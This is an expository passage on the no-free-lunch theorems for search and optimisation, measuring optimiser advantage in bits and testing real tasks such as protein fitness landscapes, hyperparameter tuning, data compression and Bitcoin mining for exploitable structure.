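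The count of closed sets treats every set of functions as equally probable, but nobody's problems come from a set drawn at random, so the rarity of closed sets doesn't show that no free lunch is irrelevant in practice. Igel and Toussaint state this assumption and ask what would follow if the rare closed sets were the ones that matter. Some real problems belong to closed sets. For example, if the owner of a combination lock chose the code at random, the possible locks form a closed set, and no order of trying codes is better than another.

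The assumption also undermines the conclusion. Suppose someone draws one of the 65,535 non-empty sets at random, then draws a function at random from that set. The set is almost certainly not closed, so some optimisers do better on it than others. But the procedure treats all sixteen functions alike, so anyone who doesn't know which set was drawn should assign each function a probability of 1/16. Under this uniform prior, all non-repeating optimisers have the same expected performance.

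The same is true when functions have unequal probabilities. Igel and Toussaint note that a distribution drawn at random has probability zero of meeting the condition, because functions with the same histogram of values would need exactly equal probabilities. Yet Wolpert proved that all optimisers perform equally well when averaged over all distributions. Some optimisers therefore do better than others under almost every distribution, but knowing only that a distribution was drawn at random doesn't tell us which ones.

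A failure of the condition may not matter much. If the four functions with a single 1 have probabilities 0.2501, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2499, no free lunch fails, but the best first guess succeeds only 25.01% of the time instead of 25%.

### Limits on neighbouring points

It is more useful to check what we know about neighbouring points. Two blade widths might be neighbours if no available width lies between them, and two bit strings might be neighbours if they differ in one bit. Igel and Toussaint require only that some pairs of points are neighbours and some are not. Shuffling the points can then separate neighbours, so a rule about neighbours that holds for a function may fail after the shuffle.

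One such rule limits steepness, the largest difference in value between neighbours. Suppose the workshop arranges its eight designs by blade width and knows that the thrusts of neighbouring designs never differ by more than 15 newtons. Thrusts of 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 55, 45 and 35 newtons obey this rule. Shuffling them can put 20 next to 60, and that step of 40 newtons breaks the rule, so the set of allowed functions is not closed under shuffling. The same is true whenever the steepness limit is smaller than the difference between the highest and lowest values of some function in the set.

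The workshop can also use the rule to work out the most that untested designs could give. If one design gives 20 newtons, its neighbours can give at most 35, and designs two steps away at most 50. Once the workshop has found a design that gives 52 newtons, it can skip all of these.

A rule could treat 7 and 8 as neighbours because they are consecutive, even though their binary forms, 0111 and 1000, differ in all four bits. The rule may also concern only one feature of a design. If thrust can't change too steeply with blade width, the set isn't closed, even if nothing is known about how thrust depends on the material.

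Another rule limits the number of local optima. Igel and Toussaint state it for minima, but it works equally well for peaks, which are points with higher values than all their neighbours. Suppose the four points A, B, C and D are labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and two points are neighbours if their labels differ in one bit. Two of the sixteen functions, 1001 and 0110, have two peaks, and no function has more. If functions with two peaks never occur in practice, fourteen functions remain. They include 0011 but not its shuffle 0110, so the set is not closed.

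The advantage this creates is small. After finding a 0 at A, the optimiser can try a neighbour, B or C, or the opposite corner, D:

| Two points tested | Chance of finding a 1 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 10/14 = 71.4% | 0.62 bits |
| Opposite corners | 11/14 = 78.6% | 0.69 bits |
| Two points at random | 73.8% | 0.64 bits |

Even the best optimiser outscores blind search by only 0.05 bits. On longer strings, this rule excludes almost no functions. For ten-bit strings and values of 0 or 1, only two of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions have the maximum of 512 peaks: the parity function, which is 1 when the string has an even number of 1s, and its opposite. Removing these two functions means the class is no longer closed under permutation, but changes the probability of any search result by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰.

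Streeter states the exact condition in terms of prediction. No free lunch holds if and only if any given value is equally likely at every unvisited point, whatever values the optimiser has already seen. Streeter describes two groups of 32-bit strings, one beginning with the hexadecimal digits ab0c and the other with f18a. Someone samples 1,000 strings from each group, finds an average value of 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and must then bet on which group will give the higher value next.

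Under no free lunch, someone choosing between the two groups should have no preference, because the difference between the samples was an extreme coincidence. Anyone willing to bet on the first group has rejected the no-free-lunch condition for that problem. The condition also implies that two strings sharing 98% of their bits are no more likely to have similar values than two strings sharing 2%. This check doesn't require a list of possible functions, and it also shows which points the optimiser should try next.

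### Functions that short programs can compute

Someone who knows nothing about neighbours can check description length. Almost no function has a program much shorter than a table of its values, as English showed, but the functions people optimise usually do. Streeter's example is a search over 500-byte strings, each with a four-byte value. A table of the values would need 2⁴⁰⁰⁵ bits, or about 10¹²⁰⁶, while the program that calculates them might take tens of megabytes.

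Machine-learning data show a similar contrast. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that almost every dataset drawn uniformly at random is highly complex, whereas real problems disproportionately produce simple data. They argue that neural networks also favour simple data.

Streeter proves that a limit on program length usually breaks closure. Consider the set of all functions that have a program of at most k bits:

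1. There are at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs of that length, so the set contains at most that many functions.
2. Choose a function with a short program and a great many shuffles. Streeter uses the remainder after dividing the point's number by v, the number of possible values.
3. If the function has more shuffles than there are programs, some of its shuffles are not in the set. The set is therefore not closed.

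For 32-byte points and one-byte values, the argument works for any limit between the length of the remainder program (tens of bytes) and about 9.3 × 10⁷⁷ bits. Streeter compares the upper figure with the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe.

The argument depends on the search space being large. A complete table of readings for the workshop's eight designs fits in 27 bits, which is shorter than almost any useful program. A limit on program length would therefore exclude nothing, and the workshop would have to rely on what it knows about neighbouring designs.

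A class of problems can meet the no-free-lunch conditions even if every function in it can be computed by a short program. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that some sets closed under permutation consist entirely of compressible functions. One example is the set of needle-in-a-haystack functions, each of which is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. For 32-byte points, a program needs 256 bits to specify the position of the 1, plus a fixed number of bits for the rest, while a table of the function's values would need 2²⁵⁶ bits.

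The two results are compatible. Streeter's set contains every function with a short enough program. It includes the remainder function but leaves out most of that function's shuffles, because they need longer programs. A needle function has only N shuffles, and all of them have short programs. So knowing that every function in a class has a short program is not enough to tell whether the class leaves out some of their shuffles.

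Streeter also notes that a failure of the condition doesn't show that any optimiser beats random search.

### The almost-no-free-lunch theorem

Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2001), in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics*, argue that no-free-lunch theorems cannot hold in realistic black-box settings. But they also prove an almost-no-free-lunch theorem: for every function a search heuristic optimises efficiently, there are many related functions on which the same heuristic does badly.

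Jansen (2012), in *CS4618 Artificial Intelligence I*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short proof for strings of n bits. Take n = 30, which gives about a billion strings, and let the function f count the 1s. Flipping one bit at a time finds the best string within 31 evaluations. The theorem allows any optimiser 2^(n/3) = 1,024 evaluations:

1. Group the strings by their first twenty bits. This gives 1,048,576 groups of 1,024 strings each.
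2. Run the optimiser on f for 1,024 evaluations. It can enter at most 1,024 groups, so there is some group that it enters with probability at most 1/1,024.
3. Change f in that group only. Give one string a value of 31, higher than any value of f, and give the other 1,023 strings any values from 0 to 30.
4. Until the optimiser enters the group, it sees the same values as before and makes the same choices. It therefore misses the new best string with probability at least 1,023/1,024.

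The third step can produce at least 31¹⁰²³ different functions, or about 10¹⁵²⁵. Each agrees with f on all but 1,024 of the billion strings. Many are hardly more complicated than f, because a program that changes f's value on a single string needs only the program for f, the string's 30 bits and a fixed number of further bits.

Droste, Jansen and Wegener conclude that every search method relies on some idea of where good points are, and can succeed only on functions whose values guide it to them. This is a fair reading, but the theorem doesn't establish how often the altered functions occur. The number 10¹⁵²⁵ counts possible functions, like the count of closed sets, and a real class of problems might contain none of them. The theorem also doesn't imply that optimisers perform equally well on any one function. On the original f, blind search with 1,024 evaluations has only a one-in-a-million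 chance of finding the best string.

The theorem also concerns only whether an optimiser finds the very best point, and missing that point has much less effect on optimisation power. Suppose the bit-flipping procedure finishes at the string of thirty 1s without evaluating any string in the altered group. At most 1,024 strings in that group are at least as good as the one it found. The procedure scores 20 bits if all 1,024 are, and 29 bits if only one string has changed. Blind search with 31 evaluations would average less than 6 bits. In general, an optimiser that finds the only best point of f scores about 2n/3 bits or more on every altered function, as long as it evaluates no string in the altered group.

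### Weighting functions by simplicity

The universal distribution makes simple functions more probable without excluding any. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter set the probability of a function f proportional to

2^(−K(f)),

where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the function's table of values, given the search space and the possible values. Up to a constant factor, this is also the probability of getting f by running a program made of random coin tosses. They argue that this distribution is natural for someone who assumes only that a computer program generated the function.

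No free lunch fails under this distribution once the search space is large enough. The proof compares two needle functions, each of which is 1 at one of the N points in the space and 0 at the rest. If the 1 is at the first point, a program of fixed length can describe the function, however large N is. But there aren't enough short programs for all N positions, so at least one position needs a program of log₂ N − 1 bits or more. The two functions have the same histogram but different probabilities. In a space of 2³⁰ points, if the first function needs 10 bits, it is at least 2¹⁹ (about 500,000) times as probable as the second, which needs at least 29.

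A second theorem shows that optimisers also differ in optimisation time, the expected number of evaluations needed to find the maximum. It again requires a search space above a certain size, which depends on the programming language.

The advantage in optimisation time is limited, because the expected time still grows in proportion to N for any computable optimiser. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter use needle functions to extend this result to incomputable optimisers. These functions are simple enough that together they keep at least a fixed share c of the probability as N grows. Any optimiser needs (N + 1)/2 evaluations on average to find a needle that is equally likely to be anywhere, so its overall average is at least c(N + 1)/2.

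If c is one in a million, for example, the average is at least 537 evaluations in a space of 2³⁰ points and about 550,000 in a space of 2⁴⁰. An optimiser could find the maximum within a hundred evaluations on every function except the rare needle functions and still have this average, because the needle functions would account for nearly all of it.

The authors warn against reading too much into these limits. They say the constant in their theorem for computable optimisers could be of the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for an optimiser with a 100-bit description. The limit would then be below one evaluation in any space of fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ points, so it would rule out nothing there. The theorem describes how optimisation time eventually grows, but it doesn't show that the advantage in a space of ordinary size is small.

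Rare needle functions have little effect on expected optimisation power after a fixed number of evaluations. Missing a needle in a space of N points lowers an optimiser's score by at most log₂ N bits. If needle functions have a total probability of one in a million, they can lower its expected score by at most 0.00004 bits in a space of 2⁴⁰ points, although they would account for most of its average search time.

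The method that Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter use for computable optimisers also gives a lower limit on the expected score. Take any deterministic optimiser that a computer can run. A short program can simulate it, find the first point it visits and construct the needle function with its 1 at that point. The optimiser scores log₂ N bits on this function with a single evaluation. The program doesn't get longer as N grows, so the function keeps at least some fixed share c of the probability, and the expected score is at least

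c log₂ N bits.

Under the universal distribution, the expected score therefore grows without limit as the space grows, even for an optimiser that evaluates the points in a fixed order. If c were one in a thousand, the lower bound would be 0.03 bits for 2³⁰ points and 1 bit for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points. In contrast, a search that picks m points truly at random has an expected score of at most H_m / ln 2 bits on every function, and therefore under any distribution.

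Simplicity helps more in supervised learning, where the task is to predict values from examples, than in search. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) present a method that favours simple explanations and, under reasonable assumptions, performs well on all structured classification problems. Searching is harder. With a needle function, predicting 0 at every point produces only one error, but finding the 1 may require searching most of the space.

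Wolpert doesn't accept results like these as refutations of no free lunch. He says they show that some algorithms do better under an assumed distribution, which is consistent with the theorems. His logic is right, but the universal distribution is still a weaker assumption than a belief in smooth functions or few peaks, since it gives every function some probability. However, simple functions can be very hard to search when performance is measured by optimisation time, and Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter conclude that simplicity alone doesn't determine how hard a function is to optimise.

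### Measuring the size of the advantage

Jansen's lecture slides use black-box complexity to measure how much an optimiser can gain from knowing the class of functions. It is the lowest average number of evaluations that any optimiser needs to find the best point, with each optimiser measured on the function in the class that is hardest for it. If the class contains a single function, the complexity is 1, because some optimiser evaluates the best point first. For any class on a search space of N points, it is at most (N + 1)/2, since random search without repeats never needs more than that on average.

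Three classes of functions on 30-bit strings illustrate the range:

| Class of functions | Black-box complexity |
|---|---|
| Number of bits that match a hidden string | at most 31 |
| Each bit and each pair of bits has its own effect, and the effects add up | at most 467 |
| 1 for a hidden string, 0 for all others | about 537 million |

In the second class, the optimiser first evaluates the string of thirty 0s, then the 30 strings with a single 1 and the 435 strings with two 1s. These 466 values determine all the effects. The optimiser calculates the best string from them and evaluates it, for a total of 467 evaluations.

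The calculation may take a very long time, because finding the best string from the effects is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the satisfiability problem. Black-box complexity excludes this work because, like the no-free-lunch theorems, it counts only evaluations.

The search space is the same size in all three classes, and if there is a single best string, finding it scores 30 bits in each. However, the number of evaluations needed to find it varies by a factor of more than ten million. No free lunch holds for the third class if every hidden string is equally probable, but in the first two some search methods can have a large advantage over others.

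*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) measures the advantage in running time instead. It studies tasks on which a solver can check any proposed answer, such as finding a mathematical proof. It starts from a classical result by Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff that, on any such task, a universal solver takes at most 2ᴸ times as long as the best specialised solver, where L is the length in bits of the specialised solver's program. For a 100-bit program, that factor is about 10³⁰.

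Experience with earlier tasks can reduce this factor, because the solver can reuse parts of old solutions. Achille and Soatto prove that the base-2 logarithm of the maximum speed-up equals the number of bits shared by past data and the new solution. If past data supply 60 of the 100 bits, the remaining factor is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

No matter how much data the solver has, the logarithm of the speed-up also can't exceed the length of the shortest program for the process that generates the tasks. If that program is 20 bits long, experience can make the solver at most about a million times faster. If the tasks come from the universal distribution, past tasks provide no speed-up, because the universal solver already favours short programs in the same way as the distribution.

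So although a simple source of tasks usually helps learning, it leaves this solver little to gain from experience. The gain is measured against a universal solver that has learned nothing, which may be too slow to be useful. The limit on this gain also can't be calculated in general, because no method can always find the length of the shortest program for a process.

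## Testing real tasks for structure

Few people can list every function their problems might contain, but anyone with a table of values can test whether an optimiser used structure in a particular problem:

1. Record the value of every point in the search space.
2. Run the optimiser on this table for m evaluations and calculate its score in bits.
3. Shuffle the values among the points at random, run the optimiser for m evaluations and score it again. Repeat with many shuffles and average the scores.
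4. Subtract the average shuffled score from the original score.

Shuffling a function's values keeps their histogram and makes every arrangement equally probable, so the no-free-lunch theorem holds for the shuffled functions. The difference between the optimiser's scores on the original and shuffled functions is the number of bits it gained from the original arrangement.

Suppose the workshop's eight designs, in order of blade width, give 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 55, 45 and 35 newtons of thrust. An engineer with three tests starts at a random design and moves to the next wider one, continuing as long as thrust improves. If thrust doesn't improve, or no wider design is left, the engineer tests the nearest untested narrower one. Averaged over the eight starting points, this rule scores 2.26 bits. When the thrust values are shuffled among the designs, the rule averages 2.06 bits, the same as blind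 search, so the engineer gained 0.20 bits from the smooth arrangement. For the procedure that flips one bit at a time in a 20-bit string, the same test gives a difference of 15.5 bits.

Shuffling is unnecessary if the optimiser never repeats a point and always makes exactly m evaluations, because its scores on shuffled functions have the same distribution as those of blind search with m evaluations. Shuffling is useful for optimisers that revisit points or stop after a variable number of evaluations. A hill-climber that stops at the first peak usually stops sooner on a shuffled function, which has more peaks, so part of the difference between its real and shuffled scores would come from making fewer evaluations. Restarting the hill-climber at new random points until it has used all m evaluations removes this effect.

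A difference of zero means only that this optimiser found no structure, since blind search scores zero on even the smoothest function. A reliably negative difference shows that the task has structure, because an optimiser that moves downhill when looking for high values can only do worse than blind search if the slopes are informative.

A positive difference may reflect luck or prior knowledge instead of anything the optimiser learned. An engineer who always starts with the fifth design scores 3 bits on this table without using the readings. Testing from random starting points on several related tasks makes luck less likely. Adding obviously bad points that the optimiser avoids also raises the difference, just as it raised the margin over blind search.

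Most search spaces are too large to tabulate, and a random sample can hide their structure. In a space of 30-bit strings, each string has 30 neighbours that differ from it in one bit. In a table of a million strings chosen at random from the billion, each string has on average only 0.03 neighbours, so a hill-climber usually has no neighbour to move to. Fixing ten of the bits and tabulating all million or so settings of the other twenty works better because it keeps neighbours together, but the result applies only to that part of the space.

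### Mapped genes and proteins

Biologists have tabulated several real objective functions in this way, by fixing most of a gene and varying a few positions. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) varied nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Nine letters with four options each give 4⁹ = 262,144 variants, so the best one scores 18 bits.

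The team edited the variants into bacteria, grew six parallel cultures with the antibiotic and sequenced the DNA before and after. Variants that became more common were fitter. This gave a fitness value for 99.7% of all variants, of which about 93% were nonfunctional.

Papkou and colleagues then removed most of the nonfunctional variants and analysed a connected network of 135,178 variants. The network had 514 peaks, which are variants fitter than all their neighbours one letter away. The researchers simulated a million adaptive walks, each starting at a random variant and moving to fitter neighbours until it reached a peak. Although only 74 of the peaks had high fitness, 76.5% of the walks ended at one of these 74.

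Papkou and colleagues also estimated that a landscape with no structure would have about as many peaks. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, found an error in this estimate. A variant has 27 neighbours, so on a randomly arranged landscape it has a 1 in 28 chance of being fitter than all of them. Papkou and colleagues applied this chance to the functional variants alone. But on average, about nine of a functional variant's neighbours are nonfunctional and therefore less fit, so its chance of being a peak is higher than 1 in 28.

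Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values instead, on this landscape and on five others from earlier experiments. They counted peaks before and after:

| What the experimenters varied | Variants measured | Peaks | Average peaks after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR gene, all measured variants | 261,382 | 4,055 | 9,342 |
| Site where *E. coli* starts making a protein | 197,890 | 2,388 | 8,932 |
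| Yeast transfer-RNA gene | 4,176 | 85 | 313 |
| Coronavirus spike protein | 32,739 | 135 | 2,042 |
| Sea anemone fluorescent protein | 8,192 | 75 | 589 |
| Bacterial antibody-binding protein | 149,362 | 182 | 2,012 |

Shuffling increased the number of peaks by a factor of 2.3 to 15. Each real count is at least 20 standard deviations below the shuffled average, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Measurement error probably makes the difference look smaller than it is, because random errors create false peaks.

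The result also depends on which points are shuffled. In the smaller DHFR network, shuffling all the values raises the number of peaks from 514 to 5,913, but shuffling only those of the functional variants raises it to 1,487. Much of the apparent structure therefore comes from the separation between functional and nonfunctional enzymes.

Having fewer peaks doesn't guarantee that a search ends at a good one. Li and Zhang calculated how often adaptive walks reach one of the highest 14% of peaks. The rate ranged from 32.4% for the fluorescent protein to 96.9%, compared with about 25% on randomly arranged landscapes. They concluded that the high success rate on the DHFR network is not a general property of fitness landscapes. That rate is also no higher than they would expect from a simple model with similar ruggedness, in which fitness falls steadily with distance from the best variant, apart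 from random variation.

These percentages compare peaks only with other peaks. A score in bits compares the end of a walk with every variant, and it has to allow for the number of evaluations. The successful walks on the DHFR network averaged 5.6 steps, which would take about 160 evaluations if the searcher checked every neighbour at each step. Blind search with 160 evaluations scores 8.2 bits on average, so a walk beats it only if fewer than about 470 of the 135,178 variants are at least as fit as the peak the walk reaches. The 74 high peaks are all among the fittest variants, but many of their neighbours are too, so a high success rate at reaching these peaks doesn't show that the walks would beat blind search.

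Prediction is another way to detect structure. *How far can you go?*, a 2026 review, reports that measuring 1,400 DHFR genotypes, about 8% of the functional ones, was enough to get 90% of the predictive power. If the values had been shuffled, those measurements would not have helped locate the remaining good variants.

More recent work uses the mapped landscapes to test search methods that learn during the search. *Efficient Searches in Protein Sequence Space Through AI-Driven Iterative Learning* (2025) uses the DHFR table. *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* (2026) tests its method with 480 samples on each of five protein landscapes. Of these five, the three with only three variable sites, including one for DHFR, have relatively few local peaks, and uphill paths lead to their best sequences.

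The 2026 method sometimes missed the best sequence of the enzyme TrpB, which was varied at four sites. Twenty possible amino acids at each site give 160,000 sequences, so a blind search with 480 samples would find the best one 0.3% of the time. An optimiser that always found it would score 17.3 bits, compared with an average of 9.7 bits for blind search.

### Hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings people choose before training a machine-learning model, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. People tune them to minimise the trained model's loss, a measure of its errors. Similar work on tuning other algorithms came first. Pushak's 2018 paper *Algorithm Configuration Landscapes* reported curves showing how performance changes as one numerical parameter varies. When performance was measured across a whole set of problem instances, 99.5% of the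 curves had a single best region, compared with 95.3% for individual instances.

Varying one parameter at a time can miss other peaks. The four-point function 1001, which has its 1s at opposite corners of a square, has a single best point along every edge but two peaks overall. In *AutoML Loss Landscapes* (2022), Pushak and Hoos tested machine-learning hyperparameters jointly. They found that the loss landscapes were highly structured, though not convex (bowl-shaped), and that most had only a few hyperparameters that interacted strongly.

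A search can need far fewer evaluations when the variables interact weakly. Suppose there are six hyperparameters with ten settings each, which gives a million combinations. If the best setting of each one doesn't depend on the others, an optimiser can find the best combination, which scores 19.9 bits, by tuning them one at a time in 55 evaluations. Blind search with 55 evaluations averages 6.6 bits. After a shuffle, tuning one setting at a time would lose its 13.3-bit advantage.

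Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained 1,024 models with random hyperparameters in each of three settings: a small language model, a fine-tuned text classifier and an image classifier. They concluded that near the best hyperparameters, the loss is approximately a quadratic function plus normally distributed noise. This region took up a third to a half of the search space.

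If we leave out the noise, their theory converts losses into bits. Let y be the loss achieved, α the lowest possible loss and γ the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly the number of independent directions that affect the loss. Near the optimum, the probability that a random configuration does at least as well is proportional to

(y − α)^(γ/2).

Halving the gap between y and α therefore adds γ/2 bits. If γ is 4, that is 2 more bits, or about four times as many random tries. Adding a hyperparameter that has no effect leaves γ unchanged. On a grid with ten settings per hyperparameter, it would multiply N by ten, but the score would stay the same because the numbers of good and bad configurations would both grow tenfold.

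However, the close fit between this theory and the results of random search is only indirect evidence that neighbouring configurations have similar losses. Random search's results depend only on how often each loss occurs, so shuffling the losses among the configurations would leave the distribution of results unchanged, and the theory would fit just as well. Lourie and colleagues also retrained some image classifiers 128 times each, but this tested their assumptions about noise, not the arrangement of the losses. Pushak and Hoos's tests are more relevant to no free lunch because they depend on which configurations are neighbours.

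### Compressing real data

A compression program can also run the shuffling test, with file size taking the place of the score. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews and a collection of recorded speech, and included the size of the decompression program in each total. They then shuffled the data and compressed it again:

| Dataset | Original order | Shuffled | Saving from the original order |
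|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB | 53% |
| Recorded speech | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB | 14% |

For the reviews, the difference is about 3.5 billion bits. They also calculated that if every possible text of that size were equally probable, the chance of one compressing so well would be below 1 in 10^(1.29 billion). That rules out the uniform prior, but the result could come from unequal letter frequencies alone, which are compatible with no free lunch. The comparison with shuffled data is a better test because shuffling preserves the frequencies.

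Very different kinds of data appear to share some of this structure. Goldblum and colleagues arranged tables of data, such as records for predicting airline delays, into images and trained a small image-recognition network on them. The network predicted well on new examples, even though the pixels' positions had no meaning.

These experiments concern prediction, and compressible data don't guarantee an easy search, as the needle-in-a-haystack functions showed. Failing to compress data also doesn't prove that they lack structure. Goldblum and colleagues note that their compressed sizes are probably far above the true minimum, and that nobody can prove mathematically that all real datasets are like the ones they tested.

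### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is a real task designed to have no usable structure. To add a block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger, a miner must find a block header (a short summary of the block) whose hash does not exceed a target set by the network. The hash is the 256-bit number produced by applying the function SHA-256 to the header twice. Changing one bit of the header produces a hash that appears unrelated to the previous one, so miners try header after header, and each hash behaves like a fresh random draw.

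The network adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks to keep the average time between blocks near ten minutes. It expresses the target as a difficulty, and the average number of hashes needed for a block is the difficulty times 2³². According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), the difficulty rose from 134.82 trillion to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026. A block now takes about 6.2 × 10²³ hashes on average, so finding one scores

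log₂(145.09 trillion) + 32 = 79.04 bits.

The increase added 0.11 bits. This score treats all valid headers as equally good. If smaller hashes counted as better, the average score would be 1.44 bits higher, because the first valid hash is equally likely to fall anywhere below the target.

Bitcoin also shows what happens when a search space becomes too small. Each header has a 32-bit field, the nonce, that miners can set to any of about 4.3 billion values. When Bitcoin began in 2009, the difficulty was 1, and trying every nonce produced one valid header on average. At the current difficulty, only about one full set of nonces in 145 trillion contains a valid header. Miners therefore also vary other parts of the block, including an "extra nonce" in its first transaction, which changes the header's summary of the transactions.

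Suppose a miner uses the extra nonce to vary 64 more bits. The search space grows from 2³² to 2⁹⁶ headers, and the highest possible count-based score rises from 32 to 96 bits. But a billion hashes have the same chance of success as before, about 1.6 in a million billion, and each extra bit of difficulty still doubles the average number of hashes needed.

The randomness is an assumption, because SHA-256 is a fixed function that a short program can compute. A table of the hashes for all 4.3 billion nonces of one header would fill 137 GB. An ordinary compression program could not shrink it, although a few kilobytes of code could reproduce it exactly. The shuffling test can also miss structure. If a hill-climber scores no better on a million real hashes than on shuffled ones, it has found no structure, but another method might. Someone who could predict which headers have small hashes would need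 fewer than 6.2 × 10²³ evaluations per block.

An observer could not detect such a method from the difficulty alone, because the difficulty rises when miners find blocks faster, whether they have bought more machines or discovered a shortcut. Miners already exploit one regularity by calculating the first part of the hash once and reusing it for many nonces. Each evaluation then takes less computation, but the number of evaluations stays the same.

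### Selection among the tasks people study

Apart from Bitcoin, every task in this section showed some structure, but nobody chose these tasks at random. Researchers tend to work on problems where they expect progress, and they are more likely to publish a search that succeeded. Suppose half of all tasks let an optimiser gain 5 bits and the other half allow no gain. If researchers report 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, the average reported gain is 4.5 bits, while the true average is 2.5.

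DHFR shows how the choice of task can bias the result. Papkou and colleagues picked three neighbouring amino-acid positions partly because mutations there often produce antibiotic resistance, so they already knew that evolution could find improvements. Their choice may also have biased the result the other way, since they point out that a less essential gene would have had more working variants and perhaps more uphill paths. Li and Zhang's wider comparison partly addresses this problem, but their other five landscapes also came from published experiments.

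People design search spaces as well as choose them. Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to sample positive hyperparameters, such as learning rates, on a logarithmic scale, within the bounds they would normally use for a grid search (which tries regularly spaced settings). This is good advice for tuning a model, but it means part of the regularity in the results comes from what people already knew when they defined the space. Benchmark designers have a similar influence, because a benchmark on which no method beats random guessing is of little use for comparing methods.

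Designers can also remove structure on purpose. Passwords and combination locks, like Bitcoin's hashes, are useful because a near miss gives no information. A survey of published optimisation studies would include few such tasks, although people rely on them every day.

Selection bias matters less to someone whose future tasks will come from the same source as the tested ones. For example, an engineer who tunes image classifiers every week can reasonably rely on results for image classifiers. The bias matters more for claims about tasks in general and for tasks that nobody has tried to solve.

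Wolpert used his example of two professors to argue that any inference from old tasks to new ones needs an assumption. Anyone who prefers an optimiser because it passed the shuffling test on earlier tasks therefore has to explain why the next task should resemble them.

### The argument from physical regularity

One explanation is the ordinary physics that Felsenstein and English used to account for smooth fitness landscapes. In other tasks too, if neighbouring points in a search space represent physically similar objects, their values should tend to be similar. Shuffling the values would destroy this similarity, so the possible arrangements of a function's values should not all be equally probable when the function comes from a physical process.

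In the DHFR landscape, for example, almost all of the working enzymes have one of two amino acids, aspartate or glutamate, at the middle position. The two are chemically similar, and their DNA codes can differ by a single letter. As a result, the 74 high peaks effectively share one enormous region from which uphill paths lead to them, and nearly half of the variants in the network can reach all 74. Papkou and colleagues expect such shared regions to be common, because the genetic code tends to keep the chemical effects of mutations small. That tendency is a product of evolution, so physics alone doesn't account for all of the structure.

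Even in an orderly world, a search has little structure to exploit if its objective is disorderly. Yudkowsky says in *Measuring Optimization Power* that cognition is impossible in a universe of maximum entropy, where there are no regularities to learn, and that completely disordered preferences over an orderly universe cause much the same problem. Bitcoin mining comes close to this. The machines obey ordinary physical laws and their engineers can predict exactly how the circuits will behave, but the objective ranks headers by a number that has no useful relation to how similar the headers are.

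The argument also depends on how people represent the candidates. An engineer can use the smooth relation between blade width and thrust if the workshop lists its propellers by width, but not if it lists them by serial number and the engineer knows nothing else about them. Some physical systems are also so sensitive that similar starting points lead to very different outcomes, as with a tossed coin.

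Physical regularity is therefore a good reason to expect no-free-lunch assumptions to fail for many tasks that involve designing or adjusting physical objects, but it is a weaker basis for predicting how many bits an optimiser will gain. The six landscapes that Li and Zhang compared all involve biological molecules that obey the same physical laws, yet shuffling multiplied the number of peaks by 2.3 in one and by 15 in another.

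The experiments also cover only small spaces. None of these six landscapes has more than fifteen variable sites, while a typical protein has hundreds of amino acids. Li and Zhang say it is unclear whether their findings apply to landscapes of realistic size. Extra variable sites could even make some searches easier, because a variant that is a peak when only nine sites can change may have a fitter neighbour once a tenth can change.
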